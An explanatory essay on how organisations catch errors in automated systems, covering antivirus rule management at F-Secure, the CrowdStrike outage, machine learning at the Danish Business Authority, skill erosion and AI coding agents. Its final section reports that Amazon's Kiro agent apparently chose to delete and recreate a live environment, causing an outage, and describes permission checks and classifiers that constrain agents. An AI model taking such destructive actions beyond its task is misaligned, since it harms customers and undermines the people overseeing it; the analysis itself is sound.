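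In another case, customers complained that F-Secure was blocking many safe addresses. Analysts traced the problem to some old rules that were too aggressive but also caught many dangerous sites. They collected all the addresses that one rule covered and found that most were Chinese or Russian sites that few customers visited. They had to decide whether to drop the rule and rely on the other checks until they had a better rule.

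F-Secure could tolerate very few false positives. An analyst described one faulty detection that affected 70 or 80 users as "a lot in our standards". If customers open 100 million safe files in a day, a rule that wrongly blocks one in a million will cause 100 false positives. Customers complain about false positives but may never notice malware that gets through, so a company that judged its rules by complaints alone would probably make them too lenient.

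### The frame problem

Salovaara and colleagues use the *frame problem* to explain why F-Secure still needed people. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it as the technical difficulty, in artificial intelligence, of telling a reasoning program which facts stay the same after an action. The 2019 article uses the term more broadly, to mean that an algorithm cannot adapt to conditions its developers did not foresee, an idea close to irreflexivity. Developers can keep adding rules, but some situations will always fall outside them, and malware writers look for those situations.

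People have a similar weakness, which the article calls *entrenchment*. An analyst who has studied one family of malware for years may assume that every odd file belongs to it. But unlike an algorithm, which someone has to rewrite, a person can notice something strange and change their mind.

Salovaara and colleagues argued that machine learning did not solve the frame problem, because a model is limited by its training data and the goal its developers set. That was reasonable in 2019 but is too strong as a general claim now. Microsoft has built an AI agent, *Project Ire*, that analyses a file without prior information about it, works out from the code what the program does and gives a verdict with evidence. In early tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged as malicious were malicious, and it found 83% of the malicious files. ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that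 can detect and reverse engineer* reports that these figures were 89% and 26% on about 4,000 harder files that would normally go to human experts. Newer models would probably do better.

An agent like this can investigate a trick that no existing rule covers, so people no longer have to do some of the expert work at F-Secure. The frame problem still applies to the fixed rules on Priya's laptop, which must give an answer almost at once. Any system that misses some malware also needs something else to catch it.

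### How F-Secure caught its own errors

Analysts assumed that the software had faults they had not found yet. At any time, the response team was improving detection of one to ten malware families that it knew it handled badly. The research unit looked for threats that nobody at the company knew about. Its staff followed security researchers online, set up vulnerable servers to attract attacks and exchanged samples with competitors.

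Experts could write, test and deploy a new rule within a day. They often began with a stopgap. When attackers exploited a flaw in Adobe's Flash player before Adobe had fixed it, an analyst asked the team on shift to add a rule that detected only the one file the analysts had. Attackers could evade the rule by changing the file, but it protected customers from that version while the analysts worked on a more general rule.

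Rules written in a hurry can cause new problems, so staff and software tested them for mistakes and conflicts before release. Analysts could also run a rule in "soft mode", which reported what the rule would have blocked without blocking it. Sometimes they released changes gradually to see whether they worked as expected. After release, they watched for sudden jumps in detections. If a new rule quickly rose to the top of the list of detections, it was either detecting a massive outbreak or wrongly flagging many safe files.

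The three checks on Priya's laptop overlapped, so malware that passed one might fail another. F-Secure's product also contained a second detection engine from an outside supplier, which collected its own samples. The separate samples matter because a second check adds little if it misses the same malware as the first.

Staff could also move work between software and people. Experts could divert or stop part of the automatic flow, examine the samples themselves and hand the work back to the software once they had better rules. For the hardest cases, they dropped their other tasks and formed a temporary team. After a serious escalation, they had to investigate why it had happened.

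### Habits of reliable organisations

Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air-traffic control centres, do dangerous work with very few accidents. Researchers call them *high-reliability organisations*. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld (1999) attributed their success to five habits, and the 2019 study found examples of all five at F-Secure.

| Habit | Meaning | Example at F-Secure |
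|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Looking for faults even when all seems well | Hunting for threats that no rule detects |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrusting the obvious explanation | Comparing verdicts from two detection engines |
| Sensitivity to operations | Knowing what is happening right now | Watching for jumps in detections |
| Commitment to resilience | Recovering from surprises and learning from them | Temporary teams and investigations afterwards |
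| Underspecification of structures | Letting a problem move to whoever can solve it | Escalation to experts |

The 2015 study had found only four of the habits. It did not observe sensitivity to operations, which Salovaara and colleagues suggested was because software managed events in real time while people analysed samples afterwards. The later study added interviews and observation of two employees at work, which may have revealed what the first had missed. But it also counted a customer complaints form as evidence of this habit, and a definition that broad would include most companies with a help desk. Such a form is useful, but it involves far less continuous attention than a flight-deck crew gives to every aircraft around them.

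The sociologist Charles Perrow was less optimistic about dangerous technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways, so that small faults combine unexpectedly, and are tightly linked, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He held that good management and training cannot remove this risk, and recommended looser links wherever possible.

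Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that people can find and anticipate the causes of accidents. F-Secure's staff partly shared both views. They accepted that no set of rules would ever be finished and that new rules might interact badly with old ones, as Perrow would expect. But they believed that a sufficiently clever analyst could explain any particular failure. Soft mode and gradual release loosen the links in Perrow's sense, because they delay a mistake's full effect.

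### How strong the evidence is

The studies are good evidence of how F-Secure organised its work but weak evidence of how well that arrangement worked. The first study used ten interviews. The second used fifteen interviews and two half-days of observation, and managers helped choose the interviewees. In the 2015 study, the researchers told interviewees about the five habits and asked for their views, so it is less surprising that they found so many examples.

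F-Secure did not share performance figures, so neither study gives an error rate. The unexplained difference between a million and 200,000 samples a day makes it hard to judge the analysts' workload. The researchers did not see an extreme escalation, so they relied on what staff remembered.

Salovaara and colleagues note that F-Secure came top in AV-Test's ratings of security software in five years of the 2010s. The five habits may explain this success, but so could talented analysts, good code or access to more samples. To find out whether the habits mattered, researchers would need to compare F-Secure with less successful companies, which may have had the same habits.

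### When errors are disputed or slow to appear

Malware is unusually well suited to this kind of correction because an expert can often settle a disagreement about a file by running it on an isolated computer and watching what it does. Outsiders can also measure both missed threats and false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) tested 20 products against real threats and marked down those with too many false alarms.

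Nobody can do the same for a housing score when people disagree about who needs a home most. In child protection, harm may take years to appear, and an investigation can change what happens to the child. Gradual release catches only errors that appear before the next stage, so if Allegheny County tried a new model on a tenth of its calls for a week, it would probably notice absurd scores but not failures to flag children in danger.

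Soft mode would transfer better. A benefits agency could run a new rule without sending any letters and have staff investigate a sample of the people it would have accused. Fast rewriting is less suitable, because a rule that changed every day would treat similar applicants differently and be hard to challenge. The agency would also need a reason to act on what it found, because people on benefits usually can't go elsewhere as F-Secure's customers could.

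### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a routine update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers (Thompson, 2024, *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)*), disrupting airlines, hospitals and emergency phone lines. The update contained detection rules, the same kind of change that F-Secure's customers downloaded several times a day. The protection itself stopped the computers from working, rather than a wrong judgement about a file.

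CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update to the company's program, Falcon, crashed Windows computers. Falcon had a template for detecting certain attacks. The template listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every test and earlier update accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the rules in the new update required a particular value. Falcon tried to read the missing item, and because part of the program runs at the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

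CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines were crashing every time they restarted, and people had to repair them by hand. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that Falcon had met a configuration "for which there was no corresponding definition of what to do", which "had not occurred before". His account sounds like the frame problem and makes the fault seem harder to foresee than it was. Both numbers were in CrowdStrike's own software, and on the day of the crash its engineers wrote a check that compares them.

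CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, but they all missed the same fault. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that approved new rules was designed on the assumption that Falcon would receive 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update partly because it trusted this program and because earlier updates had worked. An organisation preoccupied with failure would have been less reassured by those four successes, because none had used the 21st field.

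The most serious weakness was how quickly CrowdStrike released detection rules. It released new versions of Falcon's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It classed detection rules as configuration data and did not stage their release, although a rule that makes the code fail is as dangerous as bad code. Before the crash, it sent out 10 to 12 rule updates a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget.

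In some ways this looks like one of Perrow's unavoidable accidents, because several small faults combined and the damage spread too fast for anyone to stop it. But in *Consequences of Compliance*, the software engineer Nolan (2024) points out that Perrow also thought most serious accidents came from more ordinary causes, such as bad management, too few resources and pressure to produce. Nolan leaves open which kind this was, but notes that the internet company Akamai had found a way to deal with a similar problem 20 years earlier.

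CrowdStrike could have prevented a bug of this kind from reaching 8.5 million computers, though perhaps it could never have eliminated every one. If it had first sent the update to 1% of those computers, about 85,000 might have crashed, and Nolan says that faults this severe usually show up within minutes. The drawback is that everyone else would wait a little longer for protection against a new attack.

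F-Secure's methods would not necessarily have prevented the disaster. The company released changes gradually only some of the time, and both studies concentrate on wrong verdicts, not on rules that crash the computer. Testing and watching new rules would have helped only if a test had triggered the fault, or if somebody had seen the first crashes before most customers had the update.

### What CrowdStrike changed

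CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. Its tests now try a specific value in every field. The company sends new rules to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, and pauses after each step to look for problems. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and its release process.

Customers can now choose when they receive new rules. They can update test machines before important ones, or "pin" a computer to a particular version. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has since seen many customers prioritise staggered updates and testing, according to IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike’s outage impact IT teams?* (2025). But if every customer waited, CrowdStrike would learn little from its early groups, and everyone would be exposed to new attacks for longer.

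By July 2025 Falcon could also detect when a computer was crashing repeatedly and put it into a safe mode without human help, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). This is probably as valuable as the extra tests, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the next fault. The company's account gives no figures on how many bad updates the new process has stopped, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well it works.

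Customers can prepare for failures too. Nolan suggests that hospitals in the same region should be wary of all using the same software, because if it fails, none of them can take the others' patients. She also recommends practising how to work without computers. During the outage, the airline Ryanair boarded passengers using printed lists.

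## Machine learning at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority keeps Denmark's register of companies and checks the documents they file. Its mistakes can seriously harm businesses, because it can refuse to register a business or dissolve an existing one. The agency uses machine learning to find possible problems, and its employees decide what to do about them.

Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the agency from 2018 to 2020. It had about 700 employees and a register of about 809,000 companies, which filed about 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 the agency set up a Machine Learning Lab and hired its own data scientists, partly to keep the knowledge in-house.

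Most projects began with a suggestion from a case worker, an employee who handles the files and knows the rules. The lab built a prototype with the case workers' help, a steering committee decided whether to use it, and outside consultants installed and maintained it. Case workers remained responsible for judging whether the model worked properly and for retraining it. The study covered eight projects, many of which were in regular use by the time it ended.

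| Project | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Signature | Estimates whether the document founding a company has a signature |
| ID Verification | Reads the machine-readable text on an identity document |
| Company Registration | Estimates the chance that a new company is fraudulent |
| Sector Code | Suggests a company's industry code from its description of its work |
| Auditor's Statement | Estimates the chance of violations in how a company values its assets |
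| Land and Buildings | Estimates the chance that accounts break the rules on property and long-term investments |
| Bankruptcy | Estimates the chance that a company will go bankrupt |
| Recommendation | Suggests relevant content to users of the agency's website |

### From factory robots to company documents

Some of these models are much easier to understand than others. Anyone can follow a small decision tree from one question to the next. A neural network contains a huge number of values that the computer adjusts during training, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular answer. Models that are hard to explain are sometimes more accurate, so a public agency that has to justify its decisions may have to trade some accuracy for a model it can explain.

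Envelopment is a way to use a model that nobody can fully explain. The idea comes from robotics, where a robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories mark this space with stripes on the floor and keep people out of it, so the robot doesn't have to recognise a person in its way.

In the 1950s, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the underlying rule, which he called *requisite variety*. Roughly, a machine needs enough different responses to handle every situation it may meet. Engineers can satisfy the rule by making the machine more capable or, as in envelopment, by simplifying the environment it works in.

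In 2020, the philosopher Scott Robbins listed five kinds of envelope for AI, which restrict where a system works, what data it learns from, what inputs it receives, what outputs it can produce, and what purposes it serves. Asatiani and colleagues found examples of the first four at the agency but heard little discussion of purposes, probably because the law already specified what each system was for. The researchers noticed the resemblance to Robbins's list while analysing their interviews; the staff had not taken their methods from him.

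### The wooden toy animal

Suppose Sofie is opening a café and uploads a photograph of its founding document, which by law must be signed. The Signature model estimates three probabilities: that the document has a handwritten signature, a digital signature, or no signature.

In an earlier article on the same agency, *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2020) report that when a tester working for an outside supplier gave this model a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document.

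The model had learned from scans and photographs of black-and-white documents. None of its three possible answers meant "this is not a document", so it could not answer correctly. The lab had tested its work carefully by the usual standard. One data scientist described a collection of around 6,000 documents labelled by hand, some of which the team reserved for testing. Specialists agreed that the test documents were a fair sample. But this kind of test measures how well a model separates signed documents from unsigned ones, and the test set presumably included no toys.

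The agency built a filter that checks whether an image shows a document, and changed the order of work so that every image goes through the filter before the Signature model assesses it. If Sofie uploads a picture of her dog by mistake, the Signature model should never receive it. Teaching that model to recognise toys would have been less useful, since people can upload many other kinds of wrong picture.

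The filter can make mistakes too. It might reject a crumpled but valid document, or let through the wrong kind of document, such as the café's menu. Neither article reports how often this happens. Newer image models would be much less likely to confuse a toy with a signed form, but testers would still need to try inputs the developers had not thought of.

### Controlling what goes in and what comes out

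The agency trains a model on chosen data, tests it and leaves it unchanged until the next retraining. This makes errors easier to trace, because the model in use is the one that staff tested. The agency decided not to use models that keep learning from new cases as they arrive. Such a model could pick up a bias from an unusual run of cases before anybody noticed.

But a fixed model goes out of date. One case worker, whom the researchers call Daniel, recalled a time when many bakeries were committing fraud. Some colleagues wanted a model that would find more cases exactly like the ones they had already caught, but by then the people behind the bakeries had moved on to selling flowers or making computers. A model trained only on the old cases might have kept flagging honest bakers and missed the new frauds.

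Input control mattered most for identity documents. The lab used PassportEye, an existing program, to extract their text, but people photographed the documents in bad light and against varied backgrounds. The program was also sensitive to the angle of the image, and at first it gave very poor results. The lab improved the results by rotating each image before extracting the text.

The main question about outputs was whether a person could tell if the answer was right. When the Signature model classifies Sofie's form as unsigned, a case worker can check by looking at the form. If Sofie rings to ask why the agency rejected it, the worker can explain that it is unsigned without knowing how the neural network works.

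Fraud is much harder to see at a glance, so for Company Registration the lab rejected a neural network and chose *gradient boosting*, which combines many small decision trees. The 2020 article calls this an explainable model, but the 2021 article notes that boosting makes decision trees far harder to explain. The choice was probably a compromise that gave case workers some idea of which facts mattered, though they could not follow the whole calculation.

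Asatiani and colleagues also warn against using envelopment as an excuse not to look for a simpler model. There is often one that people can understand and that is about as accurate, and it would be the better choice.

### Small systems and adjustable thresholds

The lab preferred many small models to a few large ones. It connected them through an *event-driven architecture*, in which one program sends a message when something happens, such as a document arriving, and other programs respond. Because the programs depend on one another as little as possible, the agency can remove the Sector Code model if it breaks down without interrupting the signature checks.

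This is the kind of loose connection that Perrow recommended for dangerous technology. It works well against crashes, which people notice, but a plausible wrong answer can still reach the next stage of processing. If the Signature model accepts an unsigned form, the form moves on, and the next stage may treat it as signed.

Case workers could also change the *threshold*, the score at which a model flags a case. Suppose a fraud model gives 20 of 1,000 new companies a score above 0.9, and 100 a score above 0.6. A team with time for 20 investigations might set the threshold at 0.9. With more staff, it could lower the threshold to 0.6 and probably catch more fraud, but it would also investigate more honest companies. For some models, the data scientists suggested a starting threshold, which case workers could then change.

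Staff could "mute" a model altogether. They once muted one because they found its output too poor to use, and the lab took it down for retraining. A team leader said this control had done a lot to make staff accept the models. It also gave complaints an immediate effect, unlike in Allegheny County, where call screeners felt that managers paid little attention to their feedback. One risk is that staff could mute a model that was right but made extra work for them.

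Companies also have some discretion. About 160 rules check annual reports as companies file them. Some block a report until the company corrects an error. Others only trigger a warning that an entry looks unusual, which the company can ignore if it has a good reason.

### Who checks the models

According to Asatiani and colleagues, a case worker always verifies a decision suggested by a customer-facing model, so no model makes these decisions alone and someone is responsible for making sure they comply with the law. If the agency dissolves a company, the owners can go to court, where the agency must document its reasons. The team leader said that the agency legally needed to present only the human's decision. He still wanted to be able to explain the model's part, which is sensible because a case worker who relied on a bad score may have made a bad decision.

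It is unclear how complete this checking was. According to the 2020 article, case workers checked documents that the Signature model had classified as incomplete, and those it had classified with low confidence. If they checked only these, an unsigned document that the model classified as signed with high confidence would get through. The toy animal was an error of this type, since the model classified it as signed, so the final human check might have missed it. This makes the filter at the start more important.

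The study draws on 21 interviews with 14 people, including everyone in the lab, as well as internal documents and the lab's code. One author, a doctoral student, spent about every other working day at the agency and kept a diary. He could check what people said against emails and project records, but the agency provided half his funding, so he had a reason to see its work favourably.

Only two of the people interviewed were the agency's case workers, so most of the evidence about checking comes from the people who built the models. Neither article reports error rates before and after the agency introduced the models, or how many wrong suggestions the case workers caught. When the researchers call the projects successful, they mainly mean that the agency put them into service and could control them. The researchers could not examine long-term effects.

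The agency could measure the signature checks quite easily by looking for signatures in a random sample of accepted documents. Fraud detection would be harder to measure because staff learn little about companies they never investigate (the selective labels problem).

### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work

The main objection to relying on human checks is that people may lose the skill to do them. This is hardly a worry with signatures, since a new employee can spot a missing one. But checking whether a company has valued its assets correctly takes accounting knowledge, which people gain and keep largely through practice. If a model does most of these checks for ten years, its reviewers may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong.

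Three of the researchers who studied the Danish agency also studied a firm where something similar happened. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting company with nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units kept the accounts of other businesses, including records of their *fixed assets*, such as buildings, machinery and cars.

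Fixed assets lose value over time, and a company can record this loss differently in its accounts and on its tax forms. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000, writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, and can deduct 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. It deducts €25,000 for tax in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, it has deducted €43,750 for tax but only €20,000 in its accounts, and somebody has to keep track of the €23,750 difference. With hundreds of assets and changing tax laws, a mistake can be very hard to trace.

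Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of this by hand. They then got specialised software that calculated the figures and produced reports resembling the official tax form. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. It worked very well, and questions from the tax authorities, once routine, became rare.

The software could show how it had processed the data, but the accountants rarely looked. They sent its reports to the tax agency without examining them further, although they were legally responsible for the reports. When the agency asked a question, one accountant copied the software's suggested answer. The firm appointed one employee to attend outside training and teach the others, but another accountant recalled often not paying attention during the internal sessions.

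In 2015, managers decided to move the whole company to a single accounting system and withdrew the specialised software. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The one employee with up-to-date training disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, and the others had to go back to calculating in Excel.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old software had done this automatically, and the accountants had not realised it needed doing. "We kind of didn't even know", one of them said. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to find the missing amounts and correct the reports.

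The accountants then taught themselves the work again. They studied the old software's records to see how it had calculated its figures, read the tax rules and wrote their own manuals. The firm also made training compulsory. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the decision to withdraw the software.

### How reliance weakens checking

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. The work is difficult, so people rely on software to do it. The software succeeds, so they stop worrying about it. They pay less attention to how it does the work, make less effort to maintain their knowledge, and check its results less carefully. As their skill declines, the work becomes harder to do without the software, which gives them a stronger reason to rely on it.

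Managers were part of a second feedback loop. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they encouraged accountants to attend training but saw no reason to require it. They also didn't test what the accountants knew. With less pressure to keep up their skills, the accountants relied on the software even more.

The researchers adapted this model from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls *shifting the burden*, in which a quick solution removes a symptom and makes people less likely to work on a slower solution. Senge's followers illustrate it with tiredness. Coffee helps at once, so a person may put off getting more sleep and come to need more coffee. The comparison has limits, because software that does the work correctly is a real solution for as long as it is available. Many skills can safely disappear when a machine replaces them, but losing a skill is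 a problem when people remain responsible for work that requires it.

The software's reliability and its explanations may have made matters worse. Accountants who checked a report would have found nothing wrong, so checking would have seemed pointless. They also felt safer knowing an explanation was available, even though they rarely read it.

This case is good evidence that people can stop practising a skill without noticing. It is less direct evidence about catching errors, because the accountants failed when they had to work without the old software, which was not itself at fault. They had stopped examining its reports, so they would probably have missed a mistake in them too, but the case didn't test this.

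The study also relies on people's memories. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four employees had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and nobody had measured their skills before or during the years of automation. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived, so some of the problem may have been that they never learned the harder parts of the work.

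### Endoscopists and the missing polyps

Medicine provides a more direct measurement. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers, so a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

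Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the clinics had the system, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

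Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The rate with the AI on was 25.3%. Comparing that only with the unaided examinations after its introduction would have suggested that the AI was helping, even though doctors had apparently done at least as well before they had it.

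AI may not have been the only change. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The patients may have differed in ways that the records didn't show, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers it important that the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and notes that detection rates were low by American standards. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

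Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget so much. Budzyń and colleagues suggest the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. That would be a change of habit, and perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

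A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Some polyps of that size are not adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
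|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This result is reassuring, and the study was better designed in one respect, because the researchers planned it in advance and took the AI away completely. But it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14). AI also didn't help the experienced group, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

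Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the difference probably isn't just a disagreement between supporters and critics of AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further research and recommends measuring how well doctors perform both with and without AI. That seems right, because a hospital that records only the results with AI would not notice a decline in doctors' unaided performance until the system failed.

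### Ways to keep the skill

One remedy is to have people do some of the work without the tool. At the accounting firm, practice restored a lost skill, although this took a long time and happened under pressure. Practice may not prevent the loss, however. Doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so if AI caused the decline, regular unaided work was not enough to stop it. Perhaps practice helps only when people also find out how well they did.

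Rotating responsibilities could prevent knowledge from collecting in one person. If the accounting firm had assigned a different accountant to follow tax law each year, several people would have known the subject when the software disappeared. This is a reasonable lesson, but the firm didn't try it, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave methods of preventing skill erosion to future research. Someone who changes responsibilities every year may also never become an expert.

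An organisation can test reviewers by planting errors in their everyday work instead of using old cases. The Danish agency, for example, could occasionally mark an unsigned document as signed and send it to a case worker. If a team caught 80 of 100 planted errors, its estimated catch rate would be 80%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. The planted errors would have to look like the model's real mistakes, or staff would learn to spot them as tests. The agency would also have to remove any that staff missed before they took effect.

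Planted errors might keep people alert as well as measure their skill. The accountants stopped checking because they never found anything, and an occasional error would give them a reason to keep looking. Some evidence suggests that such tests can reveal a weakness. Sánchez reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. These studies didn't test whether repeated exposure to planted errors keeps people alert.

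The Danish agency already has a routine that could give case workers practice. When a model needs retraining, data scientists and case workers review its performance and the new kinds of cases coming in. One case worker said that training a model and seeing what it produced had helped him understand it much better. If case workers judged a sample of files before seeing the model's answers, they would practise the skill they need to check those answers, and the agency would learn how often they and the model disagreed.

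## AI agents that change live software

The Danish agency's Signature model could classify a form as unsigned, but a case worker decided what to do next. An AI coding agent can take the next step itself. The AI company Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. If a program breaks, a chatbot can suggest a fix, but an agent can also edit the files, test the result and install the new version.

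Engineers call the version of a program that customers use *production*. A mistake in production can stop customers from paying, while the same mistake in a private copy usually wastes some of an engineer's time.

### One agent, several settings

Suppose Tom works for an online shop and asks an agent to repair its discount codes, which have stopped working. The agent reads the shop's software, corrects a date, runs some tests and prepares to install the new version. On the most cautious setting, it needs Tom's approval before each edit or command, which makes it decision support. If Tom has turned off the approval prompts, the agent can install the new version before he looks at it, which makes the same program decision automation.

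Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several ways to control what Claude Code does. Users can approve each action, confine the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated space where it can't affect other systems, or skip the permission checks. A sandbox is safe, but somebody has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Skipping the checks takes no work but gives no protection. A newer setting, auto mode, uses a separate AI model to block actions it classifies as dangerous and allow the rest. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026.

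Tom's habits matter as much as the setting. If he approves every prompt without reading it, nobody is judging the individual action, even if the software requires his approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. That approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful person would approve too.

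Even attentive users leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and each request set off about ten actions on average. Tom decides that the discount codes need repairing, and the agent decides whether to correct one date or rebuild the checkout page. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent operating software, such as installing or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A bad execution decision is more dangerous there because customers may already be using the software.

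### The deleted environment at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times based its account on four unnamed sources.

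Amazon confirmed a disruption but called it brief and "extremely limited", without saying how long it lasted. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted the company about it.

The agent had far more power than the job needed. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role" (a role is a set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do). Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. No colleague reviewed the change first. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the agent's output did not get the approval that human work normally would. A senior AWS employee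 told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon said this was user error, not AI error, because the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It is right about the role's permissions, since an engineer with them could also have deleted the environment by typing the wrong command. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. If the newspaper's sources are correct, the agent chose to delete the environment, and an engineer making the change by hand would probably have tried something less drastic first.

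Neither side is neutral. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells coding agents, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the agents. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had pushed its engineers to use Kiro when some preferred a competitor's tool, which may have made them readier to criticise Kiro. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company. Amazon has not published details of the second incident.

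After the December outage, Amazon began requiring a second engineer to approve access to production. This is a sensible correction whichever explanation of the outage is right, and it would also catch some human mistakes.

### Bad advice from an old wiki

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions of the document.

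Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In the same reply, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user's error spread further than it should have. It is hard to see how wrong advice from an AI tool could be unrelated to AI, although it is fair to say that better systems would have contained the damage.

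This was a failure of decision support, in which the tool advised and a person decided and acted. A rule that only people may change live systems would have stopped Kiro in December but made no difference here. Call screeners in Allegheny County could resist a wrong score because they could see the original records. Amazon hasn't said whether its engineer had any other source to check, or any reason to doubt the advice.

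*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) offers an explanation that fits the wiki incident. Organisations tend to give an AI system the written procedure, while experienced staff also know its exceptions and what has gone wrong before. A long-serving engineer may know that a certain page describes a system replaced long ago. A tool that restates the page without qualification can also remove clues, such as an old date at the top, that would have warned a newcomer. The paper is conceptual, with no data, so the incident illustrates its argument but doesn't test it.

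Li and Zhao also object that "human in the loop" doesn't specify the human's role. "Check the AI's advice" is vague, whereas "Before changing this system, ask the team that runs it whether the page is current" identifies the fact the engineer is missing and who has it.

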